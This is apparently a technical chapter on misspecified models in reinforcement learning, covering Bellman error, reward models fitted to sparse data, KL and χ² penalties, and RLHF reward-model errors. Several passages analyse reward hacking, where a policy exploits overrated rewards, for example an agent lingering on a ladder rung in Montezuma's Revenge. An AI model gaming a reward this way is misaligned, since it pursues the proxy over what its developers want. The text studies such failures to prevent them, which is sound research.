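In all four cases the second-stage model puts the four state–action pairs in the right order, so it ranks the actions correctly in both states. That would be more than enough in a bandit, but in an MDP the agent also needs to know the difference between the values of the next states accurately enough to compare it with the difference in immediate rewards.

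A bigger reward in state 3 hardly helps, because the overall size of the deviations is fixed. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 increases the predicted difference only to 1.15. An agent that gets 5 points immediately from action 1 still chooses that action, and ends up with 6 points instead of 1,000.

Changing the size of the tube moves the threshold. With a size of 0.1, the predicted difference is 0.107, and the agent almost ignores the future. With a size of 20, the predicted difference is 21.4, so the agent would give up 15 points now to gain 9 later. In the two-armed bandit, the fit ordered the arms correctly whatever the size.

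The loss in state 1 can't exceed the sum of the errors in the values of states 2 and 3, which is 1.54 + 6.39 = 7.93, and the loss in the second row of the table is close to this limit. Over many stages, such losses can accumulate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard bound, which Singh and Yee proved in 1994. If every state's predicted value is within e of its optimal value, the policy that follows the predictions loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198e for γ = 0.99.

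Shaping can now change what the agent does. In the original problem, action 1 gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and the agent chooses correctly. Shaping with a potential of 20 for state 2 raises that reward to 20.5 and changes the second-stage rewards to (−19, −20, 10, 0). The true difference between the two states is now 29, but the tube reduces it to 1.14, so the agent takes action 1. It loses 8.5 points, although the shaped problem has the same optimal policy.

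A potential of 9 for state 3 has the opposite effect. The second-stage rewards become (1, 0, 1, −9), so both states have the same best reward and the tube gives them the same value. The difference of 9 is now in the immediate reward for action 2, so no model can shrink it before the agent compares its targets. The agent then chooses correctly whatever the reward for action 1 is. But finding this potential requires knowing the difference of 9 in advance.

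### Banerjee and Gopalan's condition for MDPs

Let Θ_h now be the set of parameters that rank the optimal action first in every state at stage h. Banerjee and Gopalan call an MDP robust under a behaviour policy if, at every stage h, fitting to the targets computed from any θ_{h+1} in Θ_{h+1} gives a parameter in Θ_h. The fit weights each transition by how often the behaviour policy produces it.

They also assume a margin δ, this time for the data. The condition must still hold if the frequency of any transition changes by up to δ. Their theorem (2.31 in the 2024 version) then says that with probability at least 1 − p, fitted Q-iteration finds the optimal policy after

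T ≥ ln(S²AH/p) / (2δ²)

episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of stages.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of a given transition differs from its true frequency by more than δ with probability at most 2·exp(−2δ²T). Summing over the S²AH possible transitions, the probability that any frequency is off by more than δ is at most 2S²AH·exp(−2δ²T). If all frequencies are accurate enough, the last-stage fit ranks the optimal actions first. By the condition, the fit for the preceding stage then does too, and so on back to stage 1.

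The published proof drops the factor 2 from Hoeffding's inequality, so the logarithm should contain 2S²AH/p. For the three-state problem with p = 1%, the corrected formula gives 445 episodes instead of 410 for δ = 0.1, and about 44,400 for δ = 0.01.

The behaviour policy stays the same throughout, so the theorem describes what an agent can learn from data and doesn't bound the reward it loses while collecting them. Because the policy is fixed, the feedback between estimates and choices that trapped bandit agents on a bad arm cannot occur, and the condition involves only one sampling distribution and its neighbours, while the robust region for bandits covers every distribution.

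### The example fails the condition

The condition is much stricter for the later stage. It covers every parameter that ranks the actions correctly within each state, including ones that no data from this MDP would produce.

For example, the tube of size 1 contains predictions that add 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to a common level. These predictions correctly rank action 1 first in states 2 and 3, but they give both states the same value. The targets in state 1 then differ only by the immediate rewards, so the fit wrongly ranks action 1 first there.

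Other members of the tube even give state 2 a higher value than state 3, by up to √1.5 (about 1.22), while the ranking within each state stays correct. The condition therefore holds only if action 2's immediate reward exceeds action 1's by at least that much. Banerjee and Gopalan instead assume that action 1 has the higher immediate reward, because they want an example in which a short-sighted agent fails. Under that assumption, the example violates the condition for any size of tube.

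By their calculation, the MDP is robust only if the best reward in state 3 exceeds the best reward in state 2 by more than action 1's immediate advantage, even after the tube has shrunk the difference. This condition holds when the advantage is 0.5 but not when it is 5. Their conclusion that the MDP is robust whenever state 3 has the higher best reward is therefore too broad.

Linear models have a similar problem. If θ ranks the actions correctly in every state at the later stage, so does θ/1000, which predicts almost no future reward. The targets computed from θ/1000 are nearly equal to the immediate rewards. So a linear model can meet the condition only if a fit to the immediate rewards alone ranks the optimal action first or tied for first. (There is a tie if only the last stage gives a reward.) The theorem therefore excludes every problem in which the fitted immediate reward is higher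 for a wrong action than for the optimal one, which is where an agent most needs to look ahead.

The proof only requires that the fits computed from the behaviour policy's exact frequencies rank the optimal actions first, and still do so after small changes in those frequencies. This is weaker than the condition, and someone who knows the MDP can check it with one regression per stage. The three-state problem meets this weaker requirement when action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 but not when it gives a reward of 5.

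Banerjee and Gopalan also analyse a version with random transitions and a different model class, in which the two predictions in each state differ by exactly η but each state has its own level. For small η, a state's fitted level is the average reward the behaviour policy earned there. If that policy chooses uniformly at random, states 2 and 3 get values of about 0.5 and 5, so the predicted difference between them is 4.5.

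That is closer to 9 than the tube's 1.07, but an agent that gets 5 points from action 1 still makes the wrong choice. If the behaviour policy took the better action 90% of the time in both states, the predicted difference would be 8.1, and the agent would choose correctly. The agent values the next state as if it were going to follow the behaviour policy there. This class also violates the formal condition whenever the two actions lead to different next states, because the levels of those states can take any values.

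The title of the 2024 version ends with "Bandits and MDPs", but the title and abstract of the AISTATS version by Banerjee and Gopalan mention only bandits.

### Errors that grow from stage to stage

The standard guarantees for MDPs control the size of errors instead of the ranking. An example similar to one that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996 shows that a small value error at each stage isn't enough for such a guarantee.

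Two states, A and B, both lead to B. There is nothing to choose and every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. The model predicts θ for A and 2θ for B, which is exactly right when θ = 0. Suppose a little noise at the last stage produces θ = 0.01. The prediction for B is then 0.02, which becomes the target for both states one stage earlier. With equal data from both, least squares gives

θ = (1·0.02 + 2·0.02) / (1 + 4) = 0.012.

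Each further step back multiplies θ by 1.2, so θ is about 91 fifty stages before the end. Fitted values can therefore diverge even though the model class contains the true values.

The cause is a mismatch between the model and the *Bellman backup*, the step that turns predictions for one stage into targets for the stage before. The backup of the predictions (θ, 2θ) is (2θ, 2θ), and unless θ is zero, the model can't match it. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, use a measure of this mismatch. For linear models, the *inherent Bellman error* κ is the largest value, over all stages h and all allowed θ_{h+1}, of

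min over θ_h of max over (s, a) of |φ_h(s, a)·θ_h − r_h(s, a) − E[max over a′ of φ_{h+1}(s′, a′)·θ_{h+1}]|.

In words, the model can match the backup of any of its own predictions to within κ. If κ is zero, the model class is *Bellman complete*. An error in the next state's value then does not grow as it passes back through the fit, and new errors can at most add to it.

With a single stage, κ is the misspecification error ρ. With more stages, κ is at least the ρ of the immediate rewards at each stage, because θ_{h+1} = 0 is allowed. A small κ therefore rules out the badly misspecified rewards that made the robust region interesting.

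κ also differs from ρ in that it can increase when features are added. In the example with states A and B, a model with no features predicts zero everywhere and is complete. Adding the feature with values 1 and 2 makes the model incomplete. Adding a second, independent feature makes it complete again, because it can then match any pair of values. ρ for the true values is zero in all three cases.

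The algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, ELEANOR, extends the idea behind LinUCB to several stages. LinUCB's bonus would cause trouble here, because predictions with a bonus are no longer linear in the features, and κ limits only the error for backups of linear predictions. ELEANOR instead chooses the parameters of all stages together. It maximizes the predicted value of the starting state while keeping each stage's parameters in a confidence set around its least-squares fit. With H stages, d features at each stage and K episodes, its regret is at most of order

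Hd√K + H√d·κK,

ignoring logarithms, if Q-values lie between −1 and 1. The errors of the stages add up instead of multiplying. With 10 stages, 10 features and κ = 0.01, the second term allows a loss of about 0.32 per episode. It overtakes the first term after about 100,000 episodes, again ignoring constants.

Zanette and colleagues use a sequence of hard bandit problems to prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. ELEANOR requires κ as an input, and its maximization has no known efficient solution in general. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) addresses the computational problem for MDPs without random transitions, and its regret bound also contains terms proportional to κ times the number of episodes.

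*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies agents that don't explore deliberately, in MDPs where the random events don't depend on the agent's actions. Even in this setting, its bound includes the same loss term, proportional to κK, which the paper describes as unavoidable in general.

Hong and colleagues relax the condition differently, by requiring the model to match only the backups that the algorithm computes, instead of those of every possible parameter. This kind of relaxation would let Banerjee and Gopalan's example satisfy the condition. But Hong and colleagues still take the largest error over all states and actions, and their objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy.

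### Errors in states the agent rarely visits

A maximum over all states gives an error in a state the agent never reaches the same weight as an error in a state it visits every time. Li and Yang (2024), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximum with an average. Under *locally bounded misspecification*, the model's error can be large in some states if it is small on average over the states and actions that any given policy visits.

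The exact assumption is stricter than this description. Let e(s, a) be the error in matching the backup of some value function V. For every policy, the average of |e|^m must be at most ζ^m, for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose ζ = 0.1, and the error is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. The condition for m = 1 holds if no policy spends more than 10% of its steps in that state. The condition for m = 4 lowers that limit to 0.1⁴, or one step in 10,000.

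The assumption also has to hold for policies no sensible agent would use, and for every possible V, including those the model can't express. The gap-adjusted condition for MDPs in the work of Liu, Tajdini and colleagues relaxes the first requirement by allowing more error under policies that earn less.

Li and Yang's regret bound is of order √K + ζK, times a polynomial in the number of stages and the complexity of the model class. It applies to general model classes, not only linear ones, but the ζK term allows a constant loss per episode. If ζ is unknown, the agent can start with a guess ζ′ = 1 and halve it repeatedly, running 1/ζ′² episodes with each guess. Once ζ′ falls below the true ζ, the learned policy may get worse, so the agent stops when the estimated value changes too much between two guesses and keeps the policy from the earlier one.

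Methods that learn a policy directly already had guarantees of this kind. They estimate a policy's value from the total reward of whole episodes, so they don't need predictions for the next state and can't pass on errors in them. However, they need new data for every new policy. According to Li and Yang, the best such method needed on the order of 1/e³ episodes to get within e of the best policy, compared with 1/e² for methods based on Q-values or on a model of the transitions.

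Another approach changes the weights in the regression. In the example with states A and B, if a share α of the data comes from A, each step back multiplies θ by (4 − 2α)/(4 − 3α). This factor is 1.2 for equal data, 2 if all the data come from A, and 1 if they all come from B. An agent moving through these states would spend almost all its time in B.

With a discount factor of 0.95, θ still grows by a factor of 1.14 per step when each state has equal data. If the agent starts in A and we weight the states by its discounted visits, A gets a weight of 5%. The factor is then about 0.96, and θ shrinks to the correct value of zero.

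*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) turns this into a general result for evaluating a fixed policy, without requiring completeness. If we weight each regression by how often that policy visits each state and action, the approximation error of the fitted Q-values is at most 1/(1 − c) times that of the best fit in the class, where c is below 1 and plays the same role as the 0.96 in the example.

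Finding the best policy is harder, because the right weights depend on a policy the agent doesn't know yet. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) replaces the maximum in the target with a smooth version controlled by a temperature. Reweighting then shrinks the errors only when the predictions are already close to the solution. To get that close from any starting point, the method begins at a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

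*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Foster and colleagues that, without completeness, a realizable model and data covering the relevant states and actions are not enough to learn efficiently from recorded data. But *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that an agent can evaluate a policy efficiently without assuming completeness if the data have enough coverage and consist of whole episodes instead of separate transitions, and if the Q-values of every policy are linear in the features.

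## Learned rewards with low test error and bad policies

Many agents first fit a reward model to a fixed data set, then search for the policy with the highest predicted reward. During the search they see only the model's predictions, so they can settle on an action whose reward the model overestimates and never discover the error. A bandit agent instead sees the true reward of every arm it plays, which sometimes corrects a bad model.

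Developers usually check a reward model by its test error, the error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A low test error doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy may choose actions that rarely appear in that data.

### Two drugs that are dangerous together

Suppose a hospital's patients got no drug, drug A, drug B or both. An analyst fits an additive model, which consists of a constant plus a separate effect for each drug. The model can't represent an interaction between the drugs, so it is misspecified, with ρ = 3.25. Only one patient in 10,000 got both drugs, and the others are split evenly. Without noise, least squares gives these predictions:

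| Treatment | Share of records | True mean reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.33% | 0 | 0.004 |
| Drug A | 33.33% | 2 | 1.996 |
| Drug B | 33.33% | 1 | 0.996 |
| Both | 0.01% | −10 | 2.988 |

The root-mean-square error over the records is 0.13, and the correlation between predicted and true rewards is 0.99. But a policy that maximizes the predicted reward gives every patient both drugs. Its regret, which in this section means the expected loss per decision, is 12. A test set of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of including nobody who got both drugs, in which case the test error is 0.004.

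A greedy bandit agent that started from 10,000 such records would make the same mistake. But it would refit its model to the results, and after 144 patients it would switch permanently to drug A.

If both drugs together are more common in the records, the model's error rises, but the policy can improve:

| Share of records with both drugs | Root-mean-square error | Model's first choice | Regret |
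|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.13 | both drugs | 12 |
| 1% | 1.24 | both drugs | 12 |
| 2% | 1.69 | drug A | 0 |
| 10% | 2.91 | no drug | 2 |

With a share of 2%, the test error is 13 times as large as with 0.01%, yet the policy is the best possible. With a share of 10%, the harm from the combination lowers the estimated effect of each drug so much that the model recommends neither. So when test errors are compared across data sets, the model with the lower error can have the worse policy.

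### How much regret a given error allows

Let α_a be the share of the data that comes from action a, and let e_a be the model's error on that action. We first subtract the average error over the data from every e_a, because adding a constant to all predictions doesn't change which one is highest. The error measure is then

E = √(Σ_a α_a e_a²).

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use this measure for contextual bandits. In the proof of their regret bound, they show that within one context

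|e_a| ≤ E·√(1/α_a − 1).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A rare action can have a large error because its squared error is weighted by its share of the data. In the hospital's records, an E of 0.13 means that the error is at most 0.18 on either drug alone but can be as large as 13 on the combination. The model's actual error on the combination is almost exactly 13.

As we saw, regret is at most twice the largest error, so if every action has a share of at least α_min in every context,

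regret ≤ 2E·√(1/α_min − 1).

If the data distribution is fixed and covers every action, the regret therefore goes to zero as E does. But if we fix E first, however small, some data distribution allows a very bad policy. With E = 0.01, an action 12 points worse than the best can still rank first if its share of the data is below about one in 1.4 million.

This is unavoidable when there are many actions, because their shares of the data must add up to 1. If E is 0.1 and more than 14,400 actions are each 12 points worse than the best, we can't rule out all of them, however the data is divided.

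### A test of coverage and margin

We can work out the smallest error that makes a model prefer a particular wrong action. Let b be the best action, and let action a have gap g. To rank a above b, the model must overrate a relative to b by at least g. It can split this between overrating a and underrating b, and the split that adds least to the mean squared error gives

E ≥ g / √(1/α_a + 1/α_b).

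If E is below this value for every wrong action, the model must rank the best action first. For the hospital's original records, the test looks like this:

| Wrong choice | Gap to drug A | Smallest E that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 2 | 0.82 |
| Drug B | 1 | 0.41 |
| Both drugs | 12 | 0.12 |

The additive model's E is 0.13, so the records rule out the first two mistakes but not the third. The combination has the largest gap, but its coverage is so poor that a model can wrongly choose it with less error than any other wrong choice would require.

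Applying the test requires some knowledge of the gaps and a reliable estimate of E. A small test set may provide neither. The analyst would need 100,000 records to expect even ten patients who got both drugs.

Passing the test guarantees a correct choice, but a model that fails it can also lead to one. Suppose a model predicts −1,000 for the combination and is exact on the other treatments. Its root-mean-square error is 9.9, about 76 times that of the additive model, but it still leads to the correct choice, drug A. The error on an action can be arbitrarily large without changing the choice, as long as the action's predicted reward stays below that of the best action.

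Errors shared by all actions in a context also don't change which action the agent chooses, though they can distort the fit. For example, some patients may do better whatever treatment they get. Lee and colleagues compare ordinary regression with regression on reward differences between two actions in the same context. Taking differences cancels any term that depends only on the context, but it can also make the estimates noisier, so neither method is always better for linear models. Differences wouldn't help the hospital, because its model's error depends on the treatment.

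When coverage is good, a positive gap makes regret fall faster than error. Suppose every wrong action loses at least g. In each context the loss is then either zero or at least g, so it is never more than its own square divided by g. The square is at most 2E²/α_min, with E measured in that context, and averaging over contexts gives

regret ≤ 2E² / (g·α_min).

With g = 1, α_min = 0.1 and E = 0.01, this limits regret to 0.002, while the earlier bound allows 0.06. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar speed-up for fitted Q-values, with an exponent that depends on how often the best two actions are nearly tied. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cui and Du, 2022) proves that a positive gap reduces the data needed for a regret of x from order 1/x² to order 1/x if the data cover an optimal policy.

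### Penalties for leaving the data

One remedy is to penalize policies for choosing actions that are rare in the data. Lee and colleagues analyse a *pessimistic* rule that, with a single context, subtracts E√(1/α_a − 1) from each action's predicted reward. This lowers the combination's score to −10.0 and drug A's to 1.81, so the rule chooses drug A.

The pessimistic rule is LinUCB with the sign of the bonus reversed, because an agent that can't collect new data can't reduce its uncertainty by trying an action. Its regret is at most twice the amount it subtracts for the best action, which gives a bound of 0.37 here. The data need to cover only the best action well, but the analyst has to know an upper limit on E.

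Pessimism can be necessary even when the model class contains the true reward. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards learned from people's choices between two actions. They assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers action a to action b with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(μ_a − μ_b))). They prove that, for a certain four-action bandit, the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n, while a pessimistic policy's regret falls like 1/√n.

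More data can fail to help. For example, if an action appears in only one comparison, against an action that is 1 point better, it wins with probability 27%. Adding comparisons between other actions doesn't change this probability.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar penalty from the correlation r between learned and true rewards under a *base policy*, the one that produced the data. Let σ̂ and σ be the standard deviations of the learned and true rewards under that policy. For any policy π that uses only actions the base policy sometimes takes,

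true gain / σ ≥ (1/r)·[learned gain / σ̂ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the base policy. In a bandit, χ² = Σ_a π(a)²/α_a − 1. For a policy that always plays action a, this is 1/α_a − 1, the same quantity as in the pessimistic rule.

In the hospital example, the bound guarantees that always giving drug A improves on the recorded treatments by at least 0.84 points per patient. The true improvement is 1.00. For giving both drugs together, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 11.1 points, and the true loss is 11.0.

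The bound suggests maximizing the learned reward minus σ̂√(1 − r²)·√χ². Developers of language models more often use the *KL divergence*, Σ_a π(a)·log(π(a)/α_a), which grows much more slowly when a policy favours a rare action. The two penalties give very different results for the hospital:

| Penalty | Strength | Patients given both drugs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 12 |
| √χ² | 0.128, from the bound | 0.14% | 0.02 |
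| √χ² | 0.013 | 1.8% | 0.21 |
| KL | 0.35, the best value | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| KL | 0.1 | 86% | 10.3 |

Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the odds between two actions by exp(difference in predicted reward/τ). Once τ is below about 0.12, this factor outweighs the rarity of the combination. With the √χ² penalty, the best policy is much less sensitive to the penalty's strength. However, using the bound to set that strength requires knowing r, and a small test set gives too high an estimate of r if it doesn't contain the rare action.

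Neither penalty guarantees an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem where some policy improves both rewards but their bound can't certify any improvement.

A KL penalty can also fail when extreme errors are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies learned rewards that equal the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the base policy, one response in t³ has an error above t. A policy could, once in every thousand decisions, choose a response with an error above 10,000, and otherwise follow the base policy. Its learned reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02. With errors above a million, chosen once in every 100,000 decisions, the divergence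 falls to 0.0003. If those responses are no better than usual, the true reward hardly changes.

With a *light-tailed* error, such as one that exceeds t with probability exp(−t), raising the learned reward by 10 in this way produces a KL divergence of about 10 for large t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They note that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

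In an MDP, limiting the change in each action may not be enough, because many small changes can lead the agent to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in how often the policy visits each state and action. They tested this on a simulated insulin controller, using a hand-written proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. A χ² penalty on actions gave −74.8, while one on visits gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. These are medians over five runs at the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward, information a developer would normally not have.

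### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Better coverage doesn't help if developers misinterpret people's choices. Someone who eats vegetables only for their health may appear to enjoy them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a reward model can make this mistake about every state and produce the worst possible policy.

Their example has three states, and in each the agent can stay or move:

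- **Common state.** The reward is 0. Moving succeeds with a small probability and leads to the instrumental state.
- **Instrumental state.** The reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay or move on to the terminal state.
- **Terminal state.** The reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step. When M = 21 and the success probability is 1/8, an agent that always moves spends on average eight steps per round in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 20 points per round of ten steps, or 2 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, from staying in the instrumental state forever.

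The *relative value* of a state is how much more an optimal agent expects to earn by starting there instead of in the common state. The terminal state gives 21 points but uses a step, and a step is worth 2 points on average, so its relative value is 19. The instrumental state comes one step before the terminal state and subtracts 1 point, so its relative value is 19 − 1 − 2 = 16.

Now suppose people compare two possible moves from the same state. They care about what happens later, so their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the values of the two next states in place of rewards. The standard method for learning rewards assumes that people judge only the rewards they see. With unlimited data, it matches their choices exactly when

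learned reward of s − learned reward of s′ = value of s − value of s′.

If a chain of comparisons connects all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. We can set that constant to zero:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 16 |
| Terminal | 21 | 19 |

Under the learned reward, a full round earns (16 + 19)/10 = 3.5 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 16 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. It would do better by never leaving the common state. Testing on held-out comparisons can't reveal the problem, because the learned reward predicts the choices in them as well as any model could.

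With comparisons of longer sequences, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value, and even a small share of value can cause the same failure. If the learned reward is 80% true reward and 20% value, the three states get learned rewards of 0, 2.4 and 20.6. On data from the optimal policy, these have a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. But the agent still stays in the instrumental state, because staying earns 2.4 per step and a full round earns 2.3. With M = 1,000 and a success probability of one in a thousand, a value share of just over 0.2% has the same effect.

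Other errors in this example are harmless. If the other two rewards are correct, any learned reward between −21 and 2.33 for the instrumental state leads to the best policy. The terminal state's reward can be too high by any amount, because the agent still has to complete a round to collect it. An overestimate in the instrumental state is more dangerous because the agent can collect the extra reward at every step. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because staying in place earns nothing extra.

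Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can't return often to the most rewarding states but can stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. They point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung and never collected the key.

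## Reward models for language models: harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Developers also use reward models to train language models, whose actions are whole texts, far too many for any data set to cover. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The language model, acting as the policy, then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and policy gradient makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

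The usual test of a reward model is its *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. It counts every misranked pair equally. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy.

### How a response gains probability

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues ask which errors in a reward model slow training, which make no difference and which speed it up. They study the log-linear policy from the four-action examples, with a single prompt and exact gradients. Each response y has a feature vector φ_y. We call φ_y·θ the response's *logit* to distinguish it from r(y), the score the reward model assigns. V is the policy's average score.

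If θ follows the softmax policy gradient in very small steps, the logit of response y changes at the rate

Σ_z π(z)·(r(z) − V)·(φ_z·φ_y).

Every response z therefore contributes to the change in the logit of y. The contribution is large if z is common, its score is far from the average, and its features resemble those of y. When the feature vectors are orthonormal (they have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other), only y's own term remains, and the logit of y changes at the rate π(y)(r(y) − V).

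Two kinds of error are harmless according to this formula. The first is a wrong score below the policy's average score at the start. V never falls when the gradients are exact, so training always lowers that response's logit, and how far its score is below the average makes little difference. The exceptions are when the response is the best one or shares features with responses that score well.

The other harmless error is a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never generates, because π(y) multiplies its effect. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the wrong scores then leads to nearly the same policy as training on the right ones, but only for a limited time. For the guarantee to last until time T (the number of steps multiplied by the step size), the starting probability of the misjudged responses has to shrink like exp(−10T) as T grows. For score errors of 1 and policies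 that differ by at most 1%, this probability must be below about one in a million for T = 1 and below 10⁻⁴⁵ for T = 10.

### A middling response that holds up training

An error in the reward model can also help. Suppose a policy chooses among three responses with orthonormal features. The last two columns show each logit's initial rate of change, first under the true rewards and then under a reward model that wrongly scores the middling response at −1.

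| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Logit change, true rewards | Logit change, middling response scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Middling | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Bad | 45% | −1 | −0.45 | −0.045 |

Under the true rewards, the middling response gains much faster than the best one because it is ten times as common. With a step size of 0.1, its probability passes 90% after about 55 steps, while the best response's probability eventually falls to about 1.1%. The average reward is then close to 0.8. The best response is only 0.2 above that average and the policy rarely writes it, so its logit rises by only about 0.0002 per step. It takes about 5,700 steps for the best response to reach a probability of 90%.

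With the wrong score, it needs about 130. The middling response now loses probability from the start, so the policy never gets stuck on it.

A small underestimate would not have this effect. If the reward model scored the middling response at 0, the average score would start at −0.4, and the middling response would still gain almost three times as fast as the best one.

The main theorem of Shang and colleagues covers orthonormal features and a best response with a small starting probability p. Under the true rewards, training takes at least order p^(−14/13) time to come close to the best reward. If the middling response gets the lowest score instead, training takes at most order 1/p time. The difference grows without limit as p goes to zero.

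In the proof, the best response keeps losing probability during the delay until the policy almost always produces the middling one, leaving a total probability of order p^(14/13) for all other responses. The gradient is then tiny because the other responses are so rare, and the time needed to escape is the inverse of their total probability.

The theorem is much weaker than "arbitrarily long" suggests. It guarantees only that the ratio of the two times grows like p^(−1/13), so p has to become about 8,000 times smaller for the guaranteed ratio to double. The constants are so loose that, with the rewards above and a target within 0.1 of the best reward, the two bounds separate only when p is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The theorem also assumes that the middling response starts with more than 90% of the probability. The best evidence for large delays at ordinary probabilities comes from simulations by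 Shang and colleagues, which used the same rewards and started the best response at 5%, 10% and 15%. The policy got stuck for longer when that starting probability was lower.

Swapping the true and wrong rewards gives a harmful error. Suppose the middling response has a true reward of −1 but the reward model scores it at 0.8. Training still ends at the best response, which has the highest score, but the policy spends thousands of steps producing a bad one. This differs from *reward hacking*, where a bad response scores higher than the best one and the policy can settle on it permanently.

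### Similar features can turn help into harm

When features are orthonormal, one response cannot influence another. In practice, a mediocre answer often has a lot in common with an excellent one, in which case an update that discourages the mediocre answer also discourages the excellent one.

We can see this by keeping the probabilities and rewards from the table but changing the features to (2, 1, 0) for the best response, (1, 1, 0) for the middling one and (0, 0, 1) for the bad one. Under the true rewards, their logits then change at rates of 1.45, 0.95 and −0.45. Updates that raise the middling response's logit also raise the best one's, which rises fastest, so there is no delay to avoid.

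If the reward model scores the middling response at −1, the best response still gains fastest. If the score is −3, the rates are −0.93, −0.67 and 0.41. The average score is then −1.9, so even the bad response scores above average. Pushing the middling response down now pushes the best one down even faster. The best response never becomes more than a tenth as likely as the middling one, and the policy ends on the bad response.

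Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal. If the features of the best and the middling response are similar enough, giving the middling response a low score can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one. Features with a negative inner product have the opposite effect, because the middling response lowers the best one's probability as its own rises. Under the true rewards, the policy then takes longer to reach the best response, and from some starting points it never does. For that last case, they adapt an example by Lin and colleagues, who showed the same kind of failure in policy gradient with true rewards.

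Whether an error in the reward model is harmful therefore depends on the starting policy and the features as well as on the score.

### Accuracy measures that discount harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used their classification to modify ranking accuracy. Their *harm-aware accuracy* also counts a comparison as correct if the dispreferred response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, which they estimate from ten sampled responses. They reason that training won't raise the probability of a response with a below-average score, even if it outranks a better one. They also tried versions of both measures that weight each comparison by how likely the policy is to write its responses.

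The harm-aware measure can miss serious errors. If an excellent response and a poor one both score below average, the measure counts the comparison as correct, although the policy will learn to avoid the excellent response. Human comparisons don't show how good the preferred response is, so the measure can't detect this.

The experiments testing the measures used four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public data set of rated responses. Each language model was trained separately with each of 13 reward models, three times per reward model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each accuracy measure and the gain in true reward, calculated from the published results. It also shows how much of the best available gain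 a developer would lose by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy.

| Language model | Correlation, plain accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, plain accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

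Harm-aware accuracy does clearly better for the two Llama models, but the evidence is weak. With only 13 reward models, chance often produces rank correlations of this size. The selections for both Llama models were perfect, but the same reward model happened to be the best for each. For the Qwen model, which had no instruction training, the two measures are nearly identical because its own responses score so low that hardly any dispreferred response falls below their average. Weighting by probability did not help consistently.

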